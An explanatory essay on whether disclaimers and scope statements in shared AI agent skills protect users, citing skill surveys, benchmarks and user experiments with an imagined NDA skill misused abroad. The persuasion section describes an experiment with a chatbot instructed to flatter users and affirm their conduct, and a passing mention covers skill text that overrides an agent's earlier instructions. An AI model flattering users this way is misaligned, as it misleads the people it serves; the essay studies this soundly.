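# Disclaimers and scope statements in reusable AI procedures: do they protect users or shift the checking onto them?

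## What are reusable AI procedures, and what do their authors say about their limits?

A reusable AI procedure is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code and reference files, that an AI system can follow outside the setting its author wrote it for. It might explain how to fill in PDF forms, clean up sales figures or check a contract. Other people's AI systems carry out the steps on documents the author never sees. Many authors attach statements about where the procedure works, what it is for, or who has to check the result. People disagree about whether those statements protect the users of the output or mainly leave them to do the checking. The answer depends partly on how authors package the procedures and on what an AI system reads, and when.

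### Skills and how agents load them

The most common packaged form is the skill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. Others have adopted the format. Google Cloud's *Frontmatter*, for example, lists nearly the same header fields for skill packages on Google's platform.

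A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which has a short header followed by instructions. The *Specification* for the Agent Skills standard requires two header fields, a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters covering what the skill does and when to use it. Four optional fields hold the licence, the software environment the skill needs, a list of pre-approved tools, and free-form metadata. There is no field for the intended users, the countries or document types the author has ruled out, or the person who must review the result. An author can put this information in the description, the instructions, or the metadata under a label they choose, but nothing requires an agent to look for it.

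An agent is an AI system that works through a task by reading files, running programs and using other tools. It loads skills in stages:

1. At the start of a session, the agent's software shows the model the name and description of every installed skill, at a cost of roughly 50 to 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. When a task seems to match one of the descriptions, the model opens the full SKILL.md. This step is called activation.
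3. The model follows the instructions and opens the folder's other files only as it needs them. In Anthropic's PDF skill, for instance, the directions for filling in forms sit in a separate file, which Claude reads only when there is a form to fill in.

Loading skills in stages means that an agent with twenty skills does not have to load all twenty sets of instructions in every conversation. But it also means that the effect of a stated limit depends on where the author put it. The agent loads a limit in the description from the start, one in the body only after it has chosen the skill, and one in a reference file only if something directs it to that file. Header fields other than the name and description may never reach the model. According to Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for developers and skill authors, most products with a dedicated activation tool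 strip the header before passing the instructions to the model. A person who sees only the agent's answer sees none of these statements unless the agent repeats them.

### Prompts, plugins and model cards

A shared prompt does the same work as a skill without the folder. *Nda Review*, by the developer borghei, offers a contract-review skill as text to paste into a chatbot to set up a permanent assistant. The pasted text includes the disclaimer. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* describes a plugin as a directory of skills and other components that the software installs as one unit, usually from an online catalogue.

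Much of the vocabulary for stating the limits of AI procedures comes from model cards, which document models rather than procedures. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish a one- to two-page record with it, partly to discourage use in settings the model does not suit. Their "Intended Use" section covers primary intended uses, primary intended users, and out-of-scope uses. The entry for primary intended uses might record whether a plant-recognition model is for use worldwide or in the Pacific Northwest. They based the out-of-scope entry on warning labels on food and toys and disclaimers in electronics datasheets, and one of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". They also suggested that the card name a better-suited model where one exists. The licence is listed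 separately, among the model's basic details.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted the same card to include test results, broken down by group and condition, so that readers could compare the stated use with measured performance. The skill format kept the description of a tool's purpose but has no standard place for test results.

The meaning of "out of scope" has since broadened. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) asks for potential misuse under that heading too. *Building Trust* (2024), on AI security, proposes a separate "Scope" entry for known issues that the producer "has no intent or ability to resolve". "Out of scope" can therefore mean that a tool does not work for a particular use, that nobody should use it that way, or that its producer will not fix a known issue. From here on, "scope statement" refers to the first meaning, which is the useful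 one for someone deciding whether to rely on an output.

### Five statements that people run together

Skills for reviewing non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) are good examples. An NDA is a contract in which one or both sides promise to keep confidential what they learn from the other. The skill directory skills.sh carries several, including *NDA Triage*, which sorts incoming NDAs into green, yellow and red, and Tso's *NDA Review Playbook (Commercial, Jurisdiction-Agnostic)*. Anthropic's *Legal* is the product page for a plugin that does similar work.

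| Statement | Example | What a reader learns | What a reader does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | skills.sh: "All responsibility for usage rests with the user." | The author does not accept the loss if the output is wrong | Which outputs are likely to be wrong |
| Scope statement | Tso: one-way commercial NDAs only; if the NDA is mutual, stop | Which cases the author wrote the procedure for | How well it works even on those |
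| Intended-use statement | Anthropic: built for commercial counsel, product counsel and similar teams | Whom and what the author had in mind | Whether it fails for anybody else |
| Review requirement | Anthropic: "All outputs should be reviewed by licensed attorneys." | Who ought to check before anyone relies on the result | What to look for, and who pays for the time |
| Licence term | Agent Skills: "Apache-2.0" | What anyone may do with the files, such as copy or change them | Whether the procedure suits a given task |

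Unlike a general disclaimer, a scope statement lets users check whether a skill covers a particular case. For example, they can check whether a document fits the scope "English-language NDAs only." The disclaimer "Output may contain errors" applies equally to every output, so it can't help users identify the bad ones.

In real files, disclaimers and scope statements overlap. The skills.sh skill's "Does NOT cover" list includes NDAs with more than two parties, NDAs in other languages, and legal advice. A user can check the first two against the document, but the entry about legal advice is a disclaimer under a scope heading. Anthropic offers the examples in its public skills repository for "demonstration and educational purposes only", which has the form of an intended-use statement, though anyone can install the skills and use them for real work. Many open-source licences, including Apache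 2.0, also contain a disclaimer of any warranty.

Sometimes the statements in one file conflict. The author of the skills.sh skill tells users to consult a qualified lawyer before acting on any output. Further down, the routing table sends a green NDA to a business approver with "no counsel needed". A user who obeys the first line loses most of the time the skill was meant to save, and one who follows the table has ignored the first line. (Anthropic's *NDA Triage Skill* contains the same conflict.)

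### Relevant is not the same as valid

A skill is relevant when its subject matches the task. Its output is valid when the procedure gives a result good enough to rely on for the specific document, user and place. The description field is meant to show whether a skill is relevant, but very little in the format deals with whether its output is valid.

Agent Skills, the official advice to authors, says that a skill's description "carries the entire burden of triggering" and that authors should "err on the side of being pushy" by listing the situations where the skill applies, including ones where the user never names the subject. This is sensible advice about activation, because a skill that never opens helps nobody. The guide also has authors test whether the skill opens when it shouldn't. They write about twenty sample requests, including some near misses (for a skill that analyses data files,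 a request to update formulas in an Excel budget), run each about three times, and count how often the skill opens. If it opens too often, they add a note on what it does not do, which is one way exclusions get into descriptions. This test measures only whether the skill loaded. A separate chapter covers testing the quality of the output, with its own test cases.

Research on skills draws the same distinction, though not always on purpose. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 138,133 public skill files and, for 20,000 of them, tested whether a simple word-matching search over the descriptions could find the right skill. Skills with sound descriptions came first in 88.5% of searches, compared with 82.6% for skills with faulty ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search was a stand-in for an agent's choice, since real products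 let a model choose. The result is also only about finding skills, and a skill that came first every time could still be wrong for the person who found it.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a triple S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R the supporting files, and C the "applicability conditions", which govern "when the skill should be retrieved and applied". C combines retrieving and applying, but it helps to separate them. Let C₁ be the set of tasks for which an agent should open the skill, and C₂ the set of cases in which the author has good grounds to trust the output. Pushy wording makes C₁ larger but does not change C₂. In cases that belong to C₁ but not to C₂, the agent has good reason to open the skill but gets a result nobody should use. The agent does not reliably notice the problem after opening the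 skill, and Agent Skills warns that it may follow instructions even when they do not fit the task.

### An NDA skill goes abroad

In an imagined case that later sections return to, the legal team at a US company writes a skill for reviewing standard NDAs. Nearly all the NDAs the team sees are short two-party agreements under US state law, and the skill contains the team's checklist for them. The checklist covers whether the usual exceptions are there, whether the duty of confidentiality ends after a few years, and whether someone has slipped in a non-compete clause. The description ends "use when the user wants an NDA or other business agreement checked", because salespeople tend to forget the word NDA. The team opens the body with a statement that this is not legal advice and that a lawyer must review the result, then publishes the folder.

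A small business abroad, with no lawyer on staff, installs the skill. Months later, the owner gives the agent a partnership agreement and asks if it is safe to sign. Because it is a business agreement with a confidentiality clause, the agent opens the skill, works through the checklist and reports no problems. The checklist doesn't cover how the partners split profits, who is responsible for the debts, or how a partner can leave, and the items it does include assume American law. The agreement fits the skill's description, but the skill's output is invalid for both this kind of document and this country.

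The disclaimer was accurate, but it would also have appeared above a good review. The instruction to see a lawyer might have saved the business, but the owner would have had to pay the fee they had hoped to avoid. The line "two-party NDAs under US state law only; otherwise stop" addresses the actual mistake if the agent or the owner reads it in time and acts on it.

Nobody wrote that line because everyone inside the company knew which contracts the checklist was for, and any of the lawyers would have spotted a partnership agreement at a glance. The comparison with an onboarding guide fails here, because people outside the company use the folder without the colleagues a new hire could ask. Zhang and colleagues think this pattern is common, and that many public skills look as if someone wrote them for one narrow local purpose and then shared them. They hypothesize that authors often save a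 problem-solving conversation as a file.

Skills can spread far from the people who wrote them. Zhou and colleagues list platforms holding from about 40,000 to more than 700,000 skills, and skills.sh has counted some 3,000 installs of Anthropic's *triage-nda* alone. Corrections don't easily reach the writers either. The owner abroad has a clean report and no reason to complain, so the people who know the skill's limits never hear about the problem.

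### Notice, or a transfer of work

Authors have good reason to state limits. Most give their procedures away, and they cannot foresee every country, document and user. A plain notice is honest, takes little effort, and lets adopters decide for themselves. *Building Trust* argues that stated exclusions give adopters more context for an informed decision. If authors had to answer for every use of a published checklist, many would keep theirs private, and small firms would probably lose the most. Platforms are in a similar position. In *Lawve AI*, its listing for a library of lawyer-written skills, Anthropic warns that it cannot verify the tools that outside developers make available.

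However, a one-line notice leaves every reader with something to check, and the reader is often the person least able to check it. Anthropic advises people to audit skills from less-trusted sources thoroughly, but its guidance concerns malicious code and unsafe connections. An owner who knew enough contract law to audit an NDA skill would have little need for it. The skills.sh author promises that screening "replaces 30-minute manual review" but, in the same file, leaves all responsibility with the user. The wording in *Building Trust* has a similar difficulty. It excludes both problems the producer has no *ability* to fix, because of limits in the technology, and problems the producer has no *intent* to fix and has decided to leave to someone else. An adopter reading the exclusion cannot tell which kind of problem it is.

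Defenders of the notice can reply that the realistic alternative to a free skill with a disclaimer is often no skill, and that the owner abroad could hire a lawyer either way.

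## How often do published procedures state where they apply?

The imagined legal team didn't write down which contracts its checklist was for. Surveys of real skill files suggest that this omission is common, but none of the four large surveys from 2026 counted scope statements separately. Researchers have counted how many authors say when to use a skill, and how many include warnings, checks or a way to stop.

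### When to use a skill

Hong, Imani and Ahmed (*From Anatomy to Smells*, 2026) read 238 popular skills and sorted their sections by purpose. Zhang and colleagues ran automatic text checks on their 138,133 files. Huang, Cao and colleagues (*How Agent Skills Evolve*, 2026) used a language model to label the parts of 84,200 skills on GitHub. Cao, Lu and colleagues (*Inside the Skill Market*, 2026) analysed 11,497 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces.

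| Survey | Which skills | Where the researchers looked | Share that says when or how to use the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Popular English-language skills, one per repository | Section headings in the body | 23.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Public files with almost no filtering | The description | 47.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | Software-engineering skills | The whole SKILL.md file | 51.3% |
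| Huang and colleagues | Skills with more than three recorded changes | Header and body | 71.1% |

Much of the spread comes from where the researchers looked. The first row does not count conditions written in the description, such as "use when the user wants an NDA checked", even though the official advice is to put them there, so 23.1% is a minimum. Zhang and colleagues searched descriptions with fixed text patterns, which can miss a condition in unusual wording. The last row covers skills whose authors kept working on them, and these are probably better than average.

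All four figures mainly cover statements about when to open a skill, not where its output is valid. Hong and colleagues put conditions under which a skill "should or should not be invoked" in a single category, so it is unknown how many of those files state an exclusion. They had another category for guardrail conditions, meaning constraints that prevent unwanted behaviour by the agent, but only 4.2% of the files, about ten, had a section of that kind.

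Zhang and colleagues checked for "scope mismatches" but published the rate only in combination with two other checks, for text that gives the agent a new persona and text that overrides earlier instructions. Together the three problems affected 6.8% of skills, a figure they advise treating as an upper bound. Of the 303 GitHub complaints they sorted by type, 69 were about an agent failing to find the right skill and 12 were about scope or persona. Scope problems may be rare, or users may fail to notice them, as the owner abroad did.

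Better descriptions may not even make skills much easier to find. In the retrieval test described earlier, sound descriptions did only modestly better than faulty ones. When Zhang and colleagues built the searches from only the skill's name and file path, the right skill came first in 26.7% of searches when its description was sound and 24.3% when it was faulty.

The marketplace ClawHub uses a language model to check whether each skill's instructions stay within its stated purpose. Cao and colleagues found that 23% of the software-engineering skills there passed, 53% received a note and 24% raised a concern. This security check is meant to catch skills that do more than their authors admit, so a skill could pass and still be useless outside the company that wrote it. Cao and colleagues also examined the ratings on three marketplaces and concluded that none tests whether a skill works in a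 new context.

### Warnings, checks and ways to stop

Hong and colleagues also measured how closely authors follow published advice. They extracted 26 recommendations from 29 online guides and articles, and called a breach of any one of them a "skill smell", after "code smell", a programmer's term for a pattern in code that often accompanies deeper problems. Some of the recommendations may be wrong. Hong and colleagues did not test whether smells make an agent's work worse, which they describe as an open question.

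The researchers built a detector, based mostly on a language model, and ran it on all 238 files. Two of them labelled 53 files by hand to measure its accuracy. The detector's precision was 0.79, so about one in five of its findings was wrong, judged by the human labels. It also missed about one in five of the findings the humans made (a recall of 0.78). The weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall and counts common labels for more, was 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the human labels.

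| What the file lacks | Detector, 238 files | Human readers, 53 files |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on when or how to use the skill | 44% | 23% |
| Common caveats and how to deal with them | 71% | 57% |
| Guardrails against inappropriate or impossible tasks | 67% | 53% |
| A step for validating the output | 69% | 81% |
| A way for the agent to ask a human | 77% | 72% |

The detector's figure for usage rules is almost double the human one, a disagreement that the overall score doesn't show. Hong and colleagues chose a sample of 53 to give a margin of error of about ten points. That margin is too small to explain the gap, so 44% is probably too high. The last two rows are more reliable, since both methods found that more than two-thirds of the files lacked each item. They also matter most to the owner abroad, because an agent with no instruction to ask a human has little reason to stop when the document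 turns out to be a partnership agreement.

These skills were among the most popular available, all from repositories with at least 8,000 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Hong and colleagues think the wider population of skills could be worse.

Cao and colleagues found instructions for checking the output in 73.7% of their skills, while Huang and colleagues found them in 35.2% of theirs. Differences in subject matter probably explain part of this gap. A skill for writing code can include an instruction to run the project's tests, and people who write such skills are used to doing so. There is no equivalent command for finding out whether a contract review missed something.

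### Do authors add limits later?

There is little evidence so far that authors publish a skill first and add limits once users run into trouble, although no one has studied this directly. Huang and colleagues followed skills through 750,898 recorded changes, but their list of skill components has no entry for exclusions, so they would have put a new line such as "do not use for mutual NDAs" under some other label.

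The closest evidence comes from 5,628 skills that their authors revised often. Of the changes to components, 18.6% were to steps for carrying out the task, 7.1% to instructions for recovering from failure, and 4.7% to verification. The last two shares are low partly because many skills have no recovery or verification instructions to revise.

About half of the changes were attempts to improve a skill that already worked, and 9.4% of all changes were meant to make a skill easier to find. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a design skill's author added visualization keywords to its trigger so that agents would open it for more requests, though adding keywords does not by itself make the skill valid for more cases.

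Hong and colleagues looked at the same question by studying smells. Of their 238 files, 96 had never changed after the first upload. They tracked the other 142 from October 2025 to June 2026 and found that authors rarely removed smells. In the final weeks, when all 142 files existed, the smell rates were flat.

### Model cards

Skill authors might leave out limits because the format has no place for them. Most model card authors also leave them out, even though the original model card proposal included a separate place for them.

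Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an extraction tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. The tool found a limitations entry for 16.74% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. It found no intended-use entry for any model, which suggests that it misses text outside the fields it expects. The true share with limitations is therefore probably higher. An older figure of 17.4% for completed risk and limitation sections probably comes from *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 Hugging Face model cards. The studies' methods differ too much for the two figures to establish a trend.

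Disclosure can look much better in smaller samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 Hugging Face cards, and roughly 60% of them listed out-of-scope uses. Many of the cards also mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. By contrast, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which draws on a much larger collection from July 2024, notes that most cards mention no risks.

A completed limitations section may also contain only a disclaimer. In *What's documented in AI?*, 11.6% of the completed sections included disclaimers such as "not intended for production", while 30.1% included limits of the training data and 27.2% included limits of the model. Among the 100 most popular cards, however, 89.2% of the completed sections had disclaimers. According to the study, model authors feel a need for explicit warnings because anyone can download and deploy these models. That is reasonable,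 but a count of completed sections therefore overstates how often readers learn where a model stops working.

Adding a scope field to the header would therefore not be enough to get skill authors to write scope statements. Many would probably leave it blank or paste in a disclaimer.

### What happens when a skill leaves its setting

Unstated limits would matter less if skills worked well wherever people used them. Two benchmarks test this by comparing agents' performance on the same tasks with and without a skill.

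*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the more encouraging result. It tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and office work, and a program checked each result. When agents were given skills selected by people with relevant experience, the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to files and tools) rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

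This is good evidence that a well-chosen skill can help a lot, but weaker evidence about a skill picked up from a public directory. Contributors matched the skills to the tasks, reviewers vetted both, and the organisers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills first, pass rates on three combinations fell 8 to 12 points below the level with no skill, and Zhang and colleagues found explicit signs of AI generation in at least 14.4% of files in public collections.

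Even the selected skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. (An earlier version of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, had a similar average gain but larger losses, with 16 of 84 tasks worse, one of them by 39.3 points.) Li and colleagues compared the logs of runs with and without the skills to find out why. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method, some displaced a better approach the agent would have taken without them, and some sent it to a tool it could not debug. Li and colleagues trace all three problems to skills that offer a single correct method "without applicability boundaries or lightweight fallbacks". This directly supports scope statements, but it rests on reading logs. They propose adding such boundaries to the skill header but report no test of whether that would have prevented the losses.

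*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public software skills under conditions closer to ordinary reuse. It paired each skill with a real project and ten tasks generated from the skill's own content. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task twice, once with the skill and once without. On average, they passed 76.6% of checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. With only ten tasks per skill, the test could easily have missed small effects.

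The tasks came from the skills, and the researchers loaded each skill by explicit command, so every skill was relevant and the agent never had to choose one. Most of the skills still produced no measurable improvement, usually because the agent did as well without them.

The worst losses came when a skill conflicted with the project it was used on. In one task, the agent had to add four workflow files (scripts that GitHub runs automatically) to a folder called "ci". Without the skill, it put them there and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template for such files, but the template's first line gave the folder where GitHub normally looks for a project's own workflows. With the skill loaded, the agent followed the template, put the files there instead and failed 14 checks. The template was correct for most projects, presumably including the ones its author had in mind.

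Han and colleagues found 118 pairs of runs in which adding a skill lowered the score by 50 points or more. In 39 of them, the agent's files were missing or in the wrong place. The most harmful skill, on a technique for running several operations at once in Python, lowered the average score from 83.2% to 66.2% and reduced scores on all four combinations. The models included small ones such as GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may be better at putting the user's instructions ahead of a template.

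A software test can catch a file in the wrong folder, but the owner abroad had no test to reveal that the checklist skipped the partners' debts. Neither benchmark tested a legal skill outside the country it was written for, so the size of that risk is unknown.

Besides country and document type, a skill's setting includes the model and harness that run it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the SkillsBench tasks on nine combinations of model and harness. On 36.78% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. When Han and colleagues changed only the harness, 40 of their 98 skills switched between helping and hurting. Many of those switches may be noise, because most of the effects were small. Still, an author who tests a skill carefully on one system has limited grounds for telling users of another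 that it will work.

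## Do people rely less on AI output that carries a disclaimer?

Warnings often lower people's stated trust in AI. In some experiments they also made people less likely to adopt a wrong answer or be persuaded by a one-sided argument. None of the experiments described here measured whether warnings lead people to check the output.

People's trust in AI output, their agreement with it and whether they check it can change independently. The small-business owner from the earlier example could read "this is not legal advice", trust the clean report a little less, and still sign the partnership agreement. The owner could also reject the report without checking anything. That would be the right decision in this case, but it would waste a sound report.

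### Stated trust

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a set of cards on the risks of asking AI about health. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysed the answers of 500 American adults. Of these, 384 worked through the cards, each of which named a risk, showed a conversation in which the AI's reply was inappropriate, and explained why. The other 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. Everyone then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

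Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the generic line and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about AI risks in general (d = −0.26). Adding an explanation of how language models work made no clear difference.

Every group got a warning, so the study cannot show the effect of "AI can make mistakes" by itself. It also cannot show whether the lower trust was deserved, because the five replies came directly from ChatGPT and nobody graded them.

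The researchers expected the cards to make people more confident about when to use AI for health questions. Confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did rise among participants who scored higher on a two-question test of AI knowledge. The cards also shifted people towards search engines for medical questions, but not for companionship when lonely. Losing trust in AI generally apparently does not help people identify which uses to avoid.

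*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments, which are also included in Henestrosa's doctoral dissertation, *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (2025). In the third, from August 2024, 512 German-speaking adults read an article by GPT-4 on social media and mental health. Beforehand, some read a short definition of language models, some read the definition plus the models' strengths, limitations or both, and a comparison group read nothing. Participants who read only the definition rated the article and its author no differently from the comparison group. However, a definition is hardly a warning, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of blunter wording.

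Fuller notices about the models' limitations did not change how credible people found the text, but they slightly raised the credibility of the author. Notices about the models' strengths also made the author seem more credible. Henestrosa suggests that any extra information about an unfamiliar technology may make it seem more trustworthy, and cites older research in which people relied more on an automated aid after learning why it might err.

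The two earlier experiments date from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. In the first, telling readers about AI's limitations rather than its strengths did not significantly change how credible they found two climate articles supposedly written by AI. Tone mattered much more. Readers rated the neutral article almost a point higher, on a seven-point scale, than the one with words such as "terrifying" and "shocking". In the second, information about limitations made an AI author working alone seem less credible, but had no clear effect on the credibility of the text.

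Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can create overconfidence, but the evidence is weak. The study's 52 participants rated short passages that had a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect on how much participants said the disclaimer had influenced them. Those who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so the question probably didn't measure influence. The claim that disclaimers make AI look honest rests on written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The paper compares trust scores across subjects and persuasive phrases, but not between passages with and without a disclaimer.

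### Following wrong advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people recruited online to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus. On the logic questions, the researchers supplied right and wrong advice equally often.

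One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify and adapt it, since the model might not have the full context. A third saw the model's lower-confidence words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer.

The analysis covers only cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. Over-reliance here means switching to advice that was no better than one's own answer. Under-reliance means ignoring advice that was better. Bo and colleagues combined the two in a ratio:

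R = (share who followed helpful advice) ÷ (share who followed unhelpful advice)

If R is 1, people follow good and bad advice equally often. The higher it is, the better they tell the two apart. These are the results for the logic questions:

| Form of the advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Ignored helpful advice | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 1.62 |
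| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 1.35 |
| Final answer withheld | 37% | 42% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of mistake, and only the disclaimer had a significant effect on R (p = .04). Neither reduction was significant on its own, although the one in over-reliance came close (p = .05). Bo and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so one result at p = .04 is modest evidence. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

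In the bean-jar task, the disclaimer made people more cautious but did not reliably help them tell good advice from bad. The share who almost entirely adopted an unhelpful estimate fell from 32% to 21%. For helpful estimates, the share fell from 47% to 39%, though this drop may be due to chance.

The logic result still challenges the earlier argument that a notice attached to every output cannot help anyone find the bad ones. Every piece of advice in the disclaimer group carried the same sentence, yet people seem to have become better at sorting good advice from bad. The sentence probably prompted them to use what they already knew. They had just worked through the question and could compare the model's reasoning with their own, whereas people guessing the number of jellybeans in a jar of 856 had little to compare. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first itself makes people think,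 and that many real users will skip that step. They also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer made students rely less on incorrect guidance, but those students were also supposed to be working on the problem themselves.

The owner abroad is closer to the jellybean case. Someone who has never negotiated a partnership has no first answer of their own to compare with the agent's report, and a reminder to verify the report does not give them one.

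Highlighting is closer to a warning about a particular answer, because the marks change with the text. The darker marks covered words the model had given a probability below roughly 37%, and the lighter ones covered words below about 61%. But these probabilities depend on wording as well as substance, so a correct claim can be marked and a wrong one left unmarked. Participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the words, and those who saw the highlights gained more confidence when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one.

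Other work on expressing uncertainty has been more encouraging. The health study by Zhou and colleagues cites earlier research in which telling people how confident a system was helped them match their trust to its reliability, and other research in which it reduced over-reliance. Unlike a standing disclaimer, an accurate confidence statement can be high for one answer and low for the next.

### Resisting persuasion

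Many AI answers are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and the danger with these is that the system persuades the user. Two large experiments from 2026 tested whether warnings reduce this persuasion, with nearly opposite results.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships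 and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The other two had these effects, compared with no banner:

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning (d) | Warning plus stated harms (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's moral qualities | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective the AI seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
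| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The first three rows are statistically significant and the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence, and may therefore give a false sense of protection.

That conclusion slightly overstates the results. All the effects are small, and the drop in people's belief that they were right (−0.09) is almost as large as the drop in perceived objectivity (−0.11). The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. The margins of error for the drop in people's belief that they were right extend to about 0.20, so the results rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

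Orchinik and Rand (2026) found a much stronger effect in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans, they instructed a chatbot to change participants' political views, usually by arguing against their initial position. Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or to present only one side.

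The warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%), or an average of about two points on a 100-point scale. Overall trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

One possible reason for the contrast is that the political chatbot argued against opinions people already held. They could resist it by keeping those opinions, and the warning gave them a reason to. The sycophantic chatbot told people what they wanted to hear, and resisting it meant admitting a fault. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may also work by making people feel understood, which their banners did not change. The timing differed too, since Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning before the conversation, while Ibrahim and colleagues' participants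 had a banner above it.

Like the sycophantic chatbot, a contract report that lists no problems gives the owner the answer they want, which is that it is safe to sign. Neither experiment tested this situation. A warning that makes AI output less persuasive also doesn't necessarily reduce mistakes. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may affect factual beliefs differently from political attitudes, where both sides often have reasonable arguments.

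### Checking

The disclaimer in the bean-jar and logic experiment told people to verify the advice, but the researchers asked them not to consult outside sources. This was reasonable because the researchers wanted a clean measure of whether people followed the advice. The experiment therefore shows how people reacted to an instruction to check when they weren't allowed to.

Of the study's three changes to the advice, the disclaimer added the least to the time people spent on it, while withholding the final answer added much more. People can think harder without taking longer, but there is no sign here that the disclaimer led them to examine the advice at length.

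The written comments in the health study are the closest thing to evidence about checking. After reading the risk cards, many participants wrote that people should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One participant wrote that AI's unreliability seemed to make it useless without a structured way of using it.

Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers on health warnings that found frightening messages generally work, and work better when they also tell people how to respond. The obvious response to a warning about smoking is to quit, but the right response to "AI can make mistakes" depends on the question, and the reader may not know enough to choose one.

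Some skill authors write a review requirement, such as "A lawyer must review this." This is better than a general disclaimer in that it specifies an action, though people may put it off to avoid the fee.

### Why warnings wear off

A warning changes what a reader does only if the reader notices it, understands it, decides that it applies to the case at hand, and then acts on it. Losses at each step compound. In a hypothetical case where 80% of the readers who reached each step completed it, only about 41% of all readers would act on the warning.

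Many readers don't take in a disclaimer, even in experiments where it is hard to miss. In the German study on social media and mental health, 154 of 665 otherwise eligible participants (23%) could not identify what the disclaimer had said when asked right after seeing it. In the climate study, 284 of 657 answered a similar question incorrectly. Henestrosa considers that question partly ambiguous, so the second figure probably overstates inattention. The analyses excluded these participants and still found little effect, so inattention alone can't easily explain the weak results.

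People can misread information about AI in unexpected ways. Some participants in the climate study mistook a neutral definition of AI for praise of its strengths. In the health study, one reader concluded from a card about privacy that the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

Readers may also think a warning is meant for other people. One participant in the health study was concerned for others but not personally worried, being "aware of the risks in my own use". Psychologists call this the third-person effect, and Ibrahim and colleagues offer it as one reason why general warnings about flattery have so little effect. A line like "English-language NDAs only" is harder to dismiss in this way, because the document is either in English or it isn't.

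Repetition mainly damages the first step. Bo and colleagues describe the problem as alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. Suppose an agent's reports are wrong five times in a hundred and every report carries the same disclaimer. A regular user will see it 95 times when nothing is wrong and get into the habit of skipping it, which does no harm for most reports. Better models could make this worse, because with fewer errors the warning would seem pointless even more often.

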